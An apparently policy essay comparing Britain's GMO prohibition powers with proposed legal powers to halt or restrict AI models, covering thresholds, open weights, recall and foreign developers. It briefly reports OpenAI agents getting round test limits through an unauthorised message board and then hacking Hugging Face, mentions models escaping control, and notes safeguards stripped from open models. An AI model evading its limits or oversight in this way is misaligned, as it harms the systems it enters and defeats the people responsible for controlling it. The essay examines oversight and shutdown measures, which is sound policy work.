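Section 110 gives the recipient of a notice no right to appeal to a tribunal. The usual remedy would be judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether the organism is dangerous. The minister must have used the power for its proper purpose, considered the relevant evidence, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable minister could have reached. Since Part VI exists to prevent environmental damage, a notice intended to protect a British seed company from a competitor would be unlawful.

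Courts can also fill some of the gaps in section 110. A minister may have to give reasons as a matter of fairness, even though the section does not require them, and would struggle to defend a decision made without them. The Human Rights Act 1998 protects property, including a company's, so a notice that interfered with it would have to strike a fair balance between the owner's interests and the public's. A total ban would be harder to justify if a partial one would have dealt with the risk. In urgent cases a judge can suspend a notice until the hearing.

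People can also go to court because a minister has not acted. Guy Watson, an organic vegetable grower in Devon, went to court in 1998 to try to stop a trial of modified maize near his sweetcorn. He feared its pollen would fertilise his crop and he would lose his organic certification. In *R v Secretary of State for the Environment, ex parte Watson*, the Court of Appeal accepted that the government had broken the separate rules on seed trials, but did not order anyone to destroy the maize.

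A complaint like Watson's would also face difficulties under section 110 today. Any sweetcorn kernel that inherited the modified gene would itself be a GMO, so GMOs could turn up where nobody wanted them. But losing a certificate, though it could ruin a business, is not harm to human health or the environment. Even if a grower proved a risk to the environment, section 110 would allow the minister to serve a notice but not require it.

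The same would be true of someone who wanted a minister to stop an AI model, such as a charity worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm. A judge could make the minister consider the evidence properly. If the minister still decided against a notice, the charity would usually have to take its case to Parliament or the press. Protesters who supported Watson went further and pulled up much of the maize that August.

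### Bans for reasons other than risk

Watson worried mainly about what his customers would accept, and many European governments had similar worries about modified crops. For years, EU law allowed them to restrict an approved crop only on scientific grounds. The 2001 directive let a country impose a temporary ban if new information gave it detailed reasons to think the GMO was a risk. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice considered a French ban on growing an insect-resistant maize from the American company Monsanto. It ruled that France could take emergency measures only if it showed that the situation was urgent and likely to present a clear and serious risk. A French court annulled the ban later that year.

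A 2015 EU directive also lets a country or region opt out of growing a modified crop for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy, the economic effects on farmers or the wish to keep other products free of GMOs. The government must give its reasons, and the ban must be proportionate, must not discriminate and must not contradict the EU's assessment of the environmental risks. The opt-out covers only cultivation, so people can still import and sell an approved product.

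Seventeen countries used the opt-out in 2015, as did four regions, including Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but not England. The number of opt-outs suggests that risk had never been many governments' only objection, and the directive allowed them to be open about their other reasons. But under section 110, a minister with a political objection has a reason to present it as an opinion about risk.

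Many objections to AI models have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A government might want to protect illustrators' incomes or keep AI companions away from children. These may be good reasons to legislate, but Parliament should deal with them openly, through rules that apply to every company. If a minister could use an emergency notice for any of them, nobody could be sure that a minister who cited cyberattacks in a notice had no other motive.

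### Proposals for stopping AI models

The UK has no equivalent of section 110 for AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists this as one of ten gaps and believes that the government, "accountable to Parliament", must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable. This suggests that a minister, or a regulator that answers to one, should make the final decision, rather than technical experts.

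The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to want the power to prohibit releases. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes AISI's aim as contributing to better standards and states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Leaving testing to AISI and prohibition to a minister is sensible, because companies may be more open with testers who cannot punish them, and a minister can weigh test results against matters that testers know little about, such as how many hospitals rely on the model.

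American politicians have moved faster. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July 2026 members of the House of Representatives proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models. By September, Senate negotiators wanted a similar power and a legal duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

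The three main bills now before Congress would not override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations to examine the models, whereas the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much higher threshold. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). In November a panel that advises California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended an emergency power for state officials to order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to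 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026).

The table compares these proposals with section 110. "Later review" means a company could ask a court to overturn the order afterwards, as is normal unless the final law provides otherwise.

| Scheme | Who decides | Threshold | Before or after release | Role of courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 110, for GMOs | Secretary of State | An opinion that there is a risk of damage | Either | Later review |
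| Commons committee | Government, accountable to Parliament | Unacceptable risk, once there is a definition of it | Either, by restricting or halting deployment | Later review |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce Department regulator | None, since every advanced model needs approval | Before | Later review |
| FRONTIER Act | New Commerce Department regulator | A dangerous model, but with no binding federal standards | Mainly before | Later review |
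| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger | Before, with emergency orders to halt as well | Later review |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | When the danger is imminent | Must agree first |
| California panel | State officials | The company refuses to contain a dangerous system | After | Later review |

MONITOR is closest to section 111, because a developer would have to wait for permission. The emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act are closer to section 110. They would become available almost immediately, while most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. This is a good order, because officials can use a power to stop a model from the first day but need time to recruit evaluators and write standards.

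California's proposal is narrower than it looks, because a company could avoid a shutdown by containing the system itself. That makes it a reasonable way to deal with an accident, but it would not help if officials thought a new model was too dangerous before anything had gone wrong.

### How low the threshold should be

The strongest reason for a low threshold is that officials may have to act before they understand what has happened. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits on a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and then hacked Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked ministers in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether they still thought voluntary commitments were enough after the incident. In the first hours of such an incident, outsiders cannot tell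 whether the agents have stopped or how many other systems they have entered. A minister who had to prove imminent catastrophe would have to wait for evidence that only the company could provide.

The company may also be slow to provide it. In ARI (2026), a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation and Consumer Reports argues that AI companies have not been fully open about unreleased models that escaped control. If that is right, a high threshold would reward secrecy, because the less a developer disclosed, the harder it would be for the government to make its case.

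However, the threshold in section 110 would be far too low if Parliament copied it word for word for AI. The Act's definition of damage would cover almost any capable model, so the test would not limit whom the minister could stop. The same wording causes fewer problems in GMO law because an assessor can often conclude that the risk from a small trial is negligible.

A minister with that much choice could misuse it against a company that had criticised the government, or one whose rival had promised to build a data centre in a marginal constituency. The minister might not need to serve a notice, because the threat of one could persuade a developer to change how its model answers questions about politics. Judicial review is a weak protection against threats, since a company that gives in has no decision to challenge. It can also be slow, so a developer might win its case only after its model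 had been off the market for four months and most of its customers had left.

A vague threshold is also hard for officials to apply. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that a law can authorise a shutdown in a sentence while nobody knows what evidence should trigger one or who has the authority to order it. It also raises the question of whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. Switching off a model that runs a hospital's appointments could hurt people, so an authority should find out in advance which essential services depend on each major model and how long they could manage without it.

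A single threshold cannot meet both sets of concerns, but the threshold could rise with the length and severity of the order. To restrict a model for 28 days, a minister might need only reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of one of the severe harms on the short list discussed earlier. The minister would have to publish reasons within a few days, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Extending the order would require evidence that the risk was real and that a milder restriction would not be enough. A court would have to approve any order to delete weights.

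Under this arrangement, Anthropic's high standard would apply at the end of the process instead of the beginning. A test like "imminent catastrophic risk" is fair for destroying a company's most valuable asset, but much too demanding for a short pause while people check the evidence. It would be even harder to meet for open weights, because the last useful moment to act is before publication, when any attack may be months away.

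Ministers might renew temporary orders out of habit, as governments often do with emergency powers. A limit of, say, two extensions would help, after which the minister would have to revoke the consent in the ordinary way or allow the model to be released again. Section 110 has no such limit, and a notice served in a hurry could in principle stay in force indefinitely.

### A disagreement over one model

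Suppose a developer in London has consent to offer a model from its own servers and now wants to let the model run code on customers' computers. The authority treats this as a material change and asks AISI to test it. With the safeguards off, the model breaks into a defended test network in 3 of 20 runs. The developer replies that its safeguards stop people from using the model this way, and that none of its 500 attempts to get round them succeeded. It also points out that competitors already offer the same feature, but AISI's experts are still worried.

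Both sides could be right about their own results. Three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 38%, so the capability is real but hard to measure. No successes in 500 attempts suggest that fewer than about 0.6% of similar attempts would work, but the developer's testers may have missed a method that a determined criminal would find. The two sides therefore disagree about how well the safeguards would work against people unlike those testers, and neither set of results answers that question.

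At present the developer could launch the feature and refuse further tests, because AISI relies on companies' goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). On its own, a power to prohibit could make this worse, because a cautious company lawyer would advise against volunteering for tests that might lead to a ban. The power should therefore come with compulsory access, as it does in Part VI, where inspectors can enter and take samples without the owner's consent.

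Under the different thresholds, the same evidence would lead to different results:

- A minister with a power like section 110 could forbid the feature that afternoon, since AISI's findings are ample support for an opinion that there is a risk.
- The Commerce Secretary, under the SAFE AI Act, would have to decide whether the danger was unacceptable, and might reasonably go either way.
- Officials with the power that California's panel recommended could do nothing yet, because no system has gone wrong and the company has not refused to contain one.
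- A court applying the test in Anthropic's draft would almost certainly let the feature go ahead, because nobody can point to an attack that is about to happen.

A rough calculation shows why the minister might act without being sure. Suppose the restriction would cost customers £5 million over 28 days and a serious attack would cost £500 million. The restriction would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an attack over that period by more than one percentage point. Nobody could estimate the chance of an attack to within one percentage point from 20 runs and 500 attempts. At least until someone collects better evidence, the threshold in the statute therefore determines whether the minister can act despite the uncertainty.

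Suppose the minister prohibits the new feature for 28 days but not the rest of the model. In the published reasons, the minister mentions AISI's results and explains why the developer's tests did not remove the concern. If the developer went to court, the judge would ask whether a reasonable minister could have reached that view, and would probably decide that one could. The developer would have a much better chance if it could show that the minister had ignored its evidence, or had no good reason for leaving its competitors unrestricted.

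Meanwhile AISI tests the model again with the safeguards on, using testers who have had no contact with the developer. If the testers can't get past the safeguards, the minister should withdraw the notice, even though some risk remains. If two of them get through in the first week, the developer will want to fix the fault anyway, and the authority can add a condition to the consent that keeps the feature switched off until the developer has fixed it. The hardest case would be a result in between, such as a single success that nobody can repeat. The minister could extend the prohibition once to investigate, but would then need a better reason than continuing uncertainty, because some uncertainty about a model like this will always remain.

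## Copying, detection and recall

The London developer would have to obey that notice because it runs the model on its own servers. If it had published the weights instead, other people would be running copies that the notice did not cover. The obvious objection to using GMO law for AI is that anyone can copy software at almost no cost, so rules made for organisms will fail.

Genetically modified organisms also copy themselves, and Part VI allows for this by covering their descendants. Oilseed rape multiplies without help, whereas a weights file stays where it is until a person or a program copies it. The rules were written for organisms that multiply, so if they fail for AI, it must be because of how models multiply rather than the fact that they do.

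### How organisms and models spread

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. That fits on a portable drive. At eight bits per byte, a connection of 1 gigabit per second sends the file in 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo is about this size, with 1.1 trillion parameters, and is among the recent releases compared in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

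If everyone with the file sent it to one new person at that speed, the number of copies would double every 2.2 hours, and one copy would become 1,024 in about 22 hours. A large download site can serve many people at once, so a popular model would spread faster.

Seed takes years to multiply. A farmer who sows 200 kilograms of wheat on a hectare might harvest 8 tonnes, a fortyfold increase. At that rate, a seed company starting with one kilogram would need four harvests to produce enough seed for 10,000 hectares. It could save some time by growing alternate generations in the southern hemisphere.

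A copy of a model file is also exact, so it keeps every capability of the original. When plants reproduce sexually, by contrast, some offspring may not inherit an inserted gene, and the rest carry it in a new mixture of other genes. Exact copying does help inspectors a little, because they can recognise an unaltered copy with near certainty.

Distance protects people from organisms much more than from files. Pollen may blow hundreds of metres. Seed can cross an ocean, but only in a ship or aircraft whose cargo an importer or border official can check. Someone on the other side of that ocean can download a file in 2.2 hours.

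The most important difference is probably that people copy models on purpose. Rothamsted's precautions for its camelina are mainly against accidents, such as birds carrying off seed. The people who copy a model may include those a regulator most wants to keep it from, and a precaution like the 750-metre gap will not stop them.

Finally, an escaped plant has to survive frost, weeds and herbicide, but a model file can sit on a drive for years and still work perfectly. It does need suitable hardware to run, which is its closest equivalent to a habitat. Holding the one-terabyte model in memory takes at least thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes each (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5), and somewhat more in practice because the model also needs working memory. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the minimum to seven, usually with some loss of quality.

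Few people own that much equipment, but many can rent it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, then the open model best at hacking, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models are small enough to run on a personal device. Hardware therefore limits how many copies of a large model can run at once, but it won't stop a criminal with a modest budget from using one.

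### Monitoring a modified crop

Officials know where a GM field trial is and can inspect it. In England, the GM Inspectorate, part of APHA, carries out these inspections. Its *Annual report on GMO inspection and enforcement activities in England 2017* describes the process.

Before planting, inspectors audit the consent holder's plans for storing, moving and disposing of the plants. The holder must also show that these are the plants the consent covers, for example with a PCR test, which multiplies a chosen stretch of DNA so that a laboratory can tell whether the inserted gene is there. Inspectors visit each new trial at least once while it is growing.

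After harvest, the consent holder must check for volunteers (plants that grow from seed left in the soil) and may have to leave the land fallow. The holder reports to the Secretary of State every year, and the release formally ends only when officials are satisfied that the modified plants have gone. BASF, a German chemical company, last planted modified potatoes under one consent in 2008, but the release did not end until the 2016–17 reporting year.

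The inspections are fairly thorough. According to the GM Inspectorate's *Annual report on GMO inspection and enforcement activities in England 2019*, inspectors at one site noticed that a few volunteer wheat plants had formed ears before herbicide killed them. The site manager had delayed spraying because of the weather. No seed had ripened, but the inspectors recorded a technical breach and the consent holder tightened its procedures.

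Products on the market are harder to follow, so the law relies on written records. Under a 2003 EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, a business that sells a product containing GMOs must tell the buyer in writing, and both must keep a record of the sale for five years. Officials can then trace a product through the supply chain without testing every bag.

This works only if the seller knows that the product is modified. To catch accidental mixing, inspectors audit companies that import or produce ordinary seed. The audits are voluntary, and six of the 45 eligible companies declined in 2016–17. The audits were still voluntary in 2026, according to the GM Inspectorate's *Genetic Modification Inspectorate seed audit summary information*.

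### Contaminated oilseed rape in 2000

In 1998 a GM crop in Canada apparently cross-pollinated plants producing conventional rapeseed for the company Advanta. About 1% of the resulting seed was genetically modified. British farmers sowed affected stocks on about 9,000 hectares in 1999 and about 4,700 in spring 2000, according to agriculture minister Nick Brown's statement in Hansard (2000). Farmers Weekly's *Advanta to sue MAFF over GM fiasco?* (2000) reported that up to 600 growers planted the seed that spring. Tests in Germany revealed the problem.

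Advanta learned of the contamination on 3 April and told the British government on 17 April (PA News, 2000). Ministers said nothing in public until 17 May. A speaker in Hansard's *Genetically modified crops* complained that they had by then missed the best chance of a recall, because on 17 April some farmers had bought seed but not yet planted it. Merchants may also have kept selling it. The government later admitted that it should have handled parts of the affair better (Davies, 2001, *MAFF holds up hands for GM fiasco*).

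Once the seed was sown, nobody could have removed only the modified plants, so an effective recall would have meant destroying the crop in every affected field. If each square metre held 50 plants, 1% of the crop sown in 2000 would have been about 23 million plants scattered among more than two billion others.

Brown told MPs that the government's advisers thought this unnecessary. They had already cleared the modification, known as RT73, for food use and field trials, and ACRE and the Food Standards Agency saw no risk in the new incident. Brown also said the modified plants were sterile, although the opposition's spokesman pointed out that Advanta claimed this only for "a high proportion" of them. A ministry spokeswoman told PA News that the government could order destruction only if there was a threat to health or the environment.

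Other countries have been stricter about the same modification. In 2018 the French authorities found traces of it, by then usually called GT73, in several lots of rapeseed. Farmers had sown the seed on about 8,000 hectares in France and up to 3,000 in Germany, and had to destroy the emerging crops. Britain could have required the same in 2000 if ministers had had the legal grounds and thought it worth the cost, though some seed would have lain dormant in the soil.

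An AI law would need much shorter reporting deadlines. Forty-four days passed between Advanta's discovery and the public announcement, and early action could still have prevented some of the seed from being sown. Once a model's weights are published, the chance to prevent some of the copying might last only a few hours.

### Orange petunias in 2017

The petunia case began in March 2017, when Teemu Teeri, a professor at the University of Helsinki, told the Finnish authorities that orange petunias on sale might be genetically modified (Tilli and Welling, *Report on the findings of genetically modified organisms*, 2017). Tests confirmed it. The colour came from a maize gene that researchers in Cologne had put into a petunia in an experiment published in 1987 (AgroPages, *GM petunia geneticist says modified ornamentals are likely to become more widespread*, 2017). Nobody had permission to sell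 GM petunias anywhere in the EU.

The plants soon turned up in Britain. The NFU's *GM petunias found in UK removed from sale* reproduces APHA's list of 54 suspect varieties, 37 of them known to be modified. Breeders had apparently bred the gene into one new variety after another without realising where it came from. Several of the listed varieties were red, pink or purple, and some orange petunias are not GM, so inspectors could not rely on colour.

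The recall was easy. APHA asked growers and traders which varieties they held and made sure nobody sold the modified ones. It saw no risk to people or the environment and required no special method of disposal. Dutch and German suppliers stopped selling the modified varieties and withdrew their stock, according to Seed World's *Unauthorised GM Garden Petunia Varieties with Orange Flowers* (2017). Petunias rarely survive a British winter, so those already in gardens would soon die. In 2018 an inspector saw a suspicious label at an English nursery, but the breeder showed that only the label was wrong and said it had removed all the GM lines from its stock.

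It took almost 30 years to find the petunias and perhaps one to get rid of them. Open-weight models are easier to find than to recall, because the developer announces the release on the first day and nobody can undo it afterwards. The petunia recall also depended on the trade having a limited number of breeders, who did not want to keep an illegal plant once they knew about it. Many people would hold copies of a published model, and some would want it more after a ban.

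### Finding copies of a model

Inspectors can identify an exact copy of a weights file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, so inspectors cannot use this method to identify altered copies.

A fine-tuned model is harder to identify, but fine-tuning usually makes only small changes to the weights, so comparing them with the original's often reveals the relationship. This is the closest equivalent to a PCR test on a petunia, which finds the inserted gene however much breeders have altered the flower. Inspectors need the altered model's weights to make the comparison. If a company offers the model only as an online service, they have to infer its origin from its answers.

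The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes progress on tools for identifying models and tracing their output. Criminals would have good reason to remove or forge watermarks, the hidden marks that some systems put in their output, and the report warns that people can do this by fairly simple means.

The biggest obstacle to detection is getting a sample. GMO inspectors can take a leaf from any garden centre, and they rarely have to deal with people growing banned petunias in secret. But inspectors can't sample a model running on a private computer unless its owner uses it in public.

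Records of each model's origin could still help honest users, as they could have helped the breeders of the 54 petunias. A statute could require large download sites to state which model each adaptation comes from, much as the traceability rules require sellers to declare GMOs. If testers later found a serious fault in the original, a hospital using an adaptation would know that its version might be affected.

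### Withdrawing a model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, faster than anyone can recall an organism. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* covers OpenAI's decision to halt the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns. Withdrawing a model does not remove what users have already made with it, including other models trained on its answers.

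AISI explains that a developer who releases a model's weights openly permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw it. Contracts are a poor substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* notes that people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

The table compares five kinds of release, on the assumption that nobody has stolen the hosted model's weights.

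| What is released | How officials find it | What ends it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer knows which servers run it | The developer switches it off | Hours |
| GM field trial | The consent states the location | Destroying the plants and watching the site | Days, then years of monitoring |
| GM seed mixed into a conventional crop | Seed tests and sales records | Destroying whole fields | Weeks, though some seed may lie dormant |
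| GM petunias in the trade | Genetic tests | Withdrawing stock and waiting for winter | About a year |
| Open weights | Only public copies are visible | Nothing reliable | No end |

The copying objection is therefore a weak argument against reviewing hosted models, which are easier to control than anything Part VI covers. For open weights, it is a serious objection to relying on enforcement after release. It also strengthens the case for reviewing them before release, because an authority cannot recall them afterwards.

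That review also has to assume that someone will undo the model's refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of these derive from gpt-oss, the open model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* reports that users also sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for something else.

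Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, because the model then lacks the knowledge instead of declining to share it. Bengio and colleagues think this is more promising for complex tasks such as developing weapons than for simple ones such as writing offensive text. However, finding every harmful passage in a very large dataset is difficult, and the method works poorly against hacking because the same coding skills are valuable for ordinary work. An authority should give more credit for a capability that tests show to be absent than for one the model has learned to refuse to use.

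### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of stopping an open-weight release depends partly on how soon someone else will publish an equally capable model. Raschka's comparison, dated 3 December 2026, measures this by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index.

The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag is probably longer.

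The gap in hacking ability appears to be wider. In July 2026 AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap grew over the summer. British and American testers also found Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, well behind the leading American models at hacking but better than GLM-5.2 (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

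AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. If a gap of six to seven months persisted, people could download a model with the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra by about spring 2027. This projection is rough, and AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

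Refusing consent for one open-weight release might therefore delay a capability by only a few months if other developers carried on. Even that delay can be useful, because a water company that learns of a flaw in its control system may need that long to test and install a repair without interrupting supply. But the delay helps only if the organisations at risk use it, so an authority that refuses consent should also warn them and tell them what to fix.

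### The argument over open weights

Open weights have benefits, which AISI sets out in the same analysis as the risks. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task and pay only for computing. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights. Developers also cannot change or discontinue a model that users already hold. This makes recall impossible too, so no rule can remove the danger while fully preserving that benefit.

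In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration warned in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* that restricting model weights could slow research on safety and bias, reduce outside scrutiny of models, and push investment and talent towards more permissive countries. Open models also give small businesses an alternative to paying a few large companies. US restrictions would not remove the risks if other countries left similar models unrestricted.

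Chinese models are popular and make up most of the capable open models. Hedlin therefore argues that the US should make developing safer open models a national priority, because otherwise it will leave their development to China. The same reasoning could apply in Britain. A hospital that could not download a well-tested model might choose one from a less careful developer, which would leave its patients no safer.

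Much of the AI industry is also against restrictions. In July 2026 the chip company Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights after talk of an American ban. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Each company's position matches its business fairly well. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Anthropic has never released an open-weight model.

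For an authority deciding a particular case, the most useful argument is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already obtain. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss. It delayed the release for more safety testing, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. This is close to what an authority should require, which is a test of the model without its safeguards.

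Özcan and colleagues find the approach sensible but worry that the standard changes whenever a new model appears. Risk can then accumulate, but an authority can limit this by adding a fixed baseline. Özcan and colleagues also worry that OpenAI applied the approach without outside oversight, which is a reason for independent review. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and published no comparable evaluations.

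The case for stronger safeguards before an irreversible release starts from the fact that nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sensibly lists the lack of such safeguards separately from the lack of a power to halt deployment, because that power does very little once the weights are public. The committee also expects open models to be adopted faster because they are cheap and easy to access, so models developed abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy.

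Wrongly consenting to the release of open weights is worse than wrongly refusing it, because the authority cannot take the model back. A developer who is wrongly refused can apply again with better evidence, and users lose some months. This difference justifies a stricter test for open weights than for hosted access, but not a ban, since months of delay for every open model would add up to a large loss for researchers and small companies.

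For some open models, notice would be enough. When Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, people could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on Raschka's general index. If Kimi had also scored higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, refusing consent for Ergo would have protected hardly anyone. Kimi would have deserved a full review, if Britain could have required one.

If an authority refuses consent to release a model, an equivalent of the GMO exemption for supply under containment would preserve much of the research benefit. The developer could give the weights to universities and security companies that agreed to keep them on protected computers. Özcan and colleagues similarly suggest making some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. However, the risk of theft rises with the number of organisations that hold the weights. The arrangement also would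 not help a small company that wants to build a product.

### After the first copy is public

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model without consent, and the minister serves a prohibition notice the next morning. The developer must stop distributing the file, but thousands of people may already have it. The minister would have to serve a separate notice on each of them who is within the minister's jurisdiction.

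The first would go to download sites. Removing the main public copies would make the model harder to find for someone with little skill who started looking six months later. It would also remove the convenient page where users find updates and adapted versions. The benefit is modest, because private copies would remain and people would probably share the file in other ways, but removal would take little effort.

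Notices to companies that rent out computing would probably do more. A trillion-parameter model needs so much hardware that many users would pay a provider to run it. A British provider that received a notice would have to stop offering the model. It could check customers' files against known hashes, but it might miss altered copies, and inspecting private files more closely would intrude on customers who had done nothing wrong. This kind of control would not work at all for a model that runs on a laptop.

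A prohibition would also keep the model out of ordinary commerce. Banks, software companies and public bodies would not want to break the law, so they would remove it from their products, as the petunia breeders removed the GM lines from their stocks. This would help if the model were dangerous in normal use, for instance because it sometimes deleted users' data, but much less if the danger came from criminals, who would ignore the notice.

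In that case a total ban could make matters worse. Defenders need to know what attackers can do with the model, and the quickest way to find out is to run it. The notice should therefore exempt security researchers and AISI, and perhaps hospitals and water companies that want to test their own systems against it.

The minister could also order private individuals to delete their copies, since section 110 covers keeping as well as releasing. Such an order would be almost impossible to enforce, because inspectors would have to identify the holders and search their computers, and could never be sure they had found every copy. Inspectors would do better to focus on companies that run the model for other people, since one notice to such a company might stop thousands of people from using it.

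## One country's rules and models made abroad

A British hosting company has to obey a notice because its staff, servers and bank accounts are in Britain. Most of the leading models come from companies based elsewhere, and the government's main argument against an AI law is that such a law would either fail to reach those companies or drive them away. Regulators applying Part VI of the *Environmental Protection Act 1990* have also had to deal with foreign companies, because American and continental European firms developed most of the modified crops that anyone has wanted to sell in Britain.

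### How GMO law reaches foreign companies

Part VI regulates importing, acquiring, releasing and marketing GMOs in Great Britain. It does not cover what a seed company does in Iowa, but it applies once the seed arrives in Britain or someone offers it for sale there. Seed has to come by ship, lorry or aircraft, and someone in Britain has to unload, store and sell it. A British court can punish that person even if the company that bred the seed has no office in Britain.

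A foreign company usually wants to keep selling, so it has a reason to cooperate. The EU's 2003 regulation on GM food and feed also requires foreign applicants to have a representative established in the EU, so officials always have someone there to hold responsible.

Loss of access to a market can be a powerful sanction. In August 2006 the US government announced that traces of LLRICE601, an unapproved modified rice, had got into American supplies of long-grain rice. Within days the EU, which then included Britain, required every consignment to carry a laboratory certificate showing it was free of the modification. European officials had no power to inspect American fields, but they could turn away shipments. In 2011 Bayer, the German company responsible for the rice, agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle claims from American growers, who had lost export sales.

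Exporting countries can challenge these rules. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about the EU's slow approvals, and in 2006 a panel found that the EU had caused undue delay. But the EU kept its system of prior approval, so the ruling was mainly a warning to decide applications on time. An American government that disliked a British AI law would probably threaten tariffs instead of waiting three years for a panel's ruling.

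### Different rules within the UK

Import checks work much less well inside the UK, where nobody inspects lorries between England and Scotland. England's lighter regime for precision bred plants does not apply in Scotland or Wales, where the same plants still count as GMOs. But the United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020 generally allows goods lawfully on sale in one part of Great Britain to be sold in the others. The UK government considered that this includes products from precision bred plants, which would let a shop in Cardiff sell an English gene-edited tomato. Scottish and Welsh ministers objected that this weakened their control over GMOs.

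The 2020 Act's principle covers selling seed but not growing it. A Scottish farmer could apparently buy precision bred seed from an English merchant, but would still need consent under Scottish rules to sow it. To enforce this, officials would have to rely on sales records and the farmer's honesty. Some farms also straddle the border between England and Wales.

Northern Ireland has its own GMO legislation and still applies EU rules to GMOs on its market, under the UK-EU arrangements for its trade after Brexit. A seed company that wants to sell one variety throughout the UK may therefore have to satisfy both British and EU law.

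Parliament could avoid these internal differences for AI, because Westminster controls internet services, while environmental protection is largely devolved. It would still face the problem that a strict rule loses much of its force when products arrive freely from somewhere more permissive.

### Models that cross the border without a ship

Hosted access to a foreign model would not count as an import under Part VI, because the weights stay on a server in, say, Virginia and only text is sent to and from the UK. The developer is still marketing the model to British customers. Part VI does not have to specify where marketing happens, since the goods are normally in the country already, but an AI statute would. It could use the wording of the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers a foreign service that has a significant number of users in the UK or treats the UK as a target market.

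With open weights, the importer is whoever downloads the file. A literal copy of Part VI would make a student in Leeds responsible for assessing a model published by a company in Beijing. The student could not do this competently, and the authority would not know about most of the downloads. The duty should fall on the publisher where possible, and otherwise on businesses that offer the model to others.

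A more important difference between AI and crops is that people abroad can use a model to cause harm in Britain, whereas modified maize growing in Iowa cannot crowd out wild flowers in Devon. A criminal overseas can use a model to attack a British hospital whether or not Britain has approved it. Requiring British consent would mainly reduce the risk from people in Britain and from British products built on the model. It would do little about the risk from people elsewhere, unless the developer improved the model's safeguards worldwide to satisfy the British authority.

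Developers might apply UK rules to their models worldwide, because keeping a separate version for one country is a nuisance. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) calls this possibility a "London Effect". The paper reports the conclusions of an expert meeting held when the government still planned to legislate.

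### The government's objection

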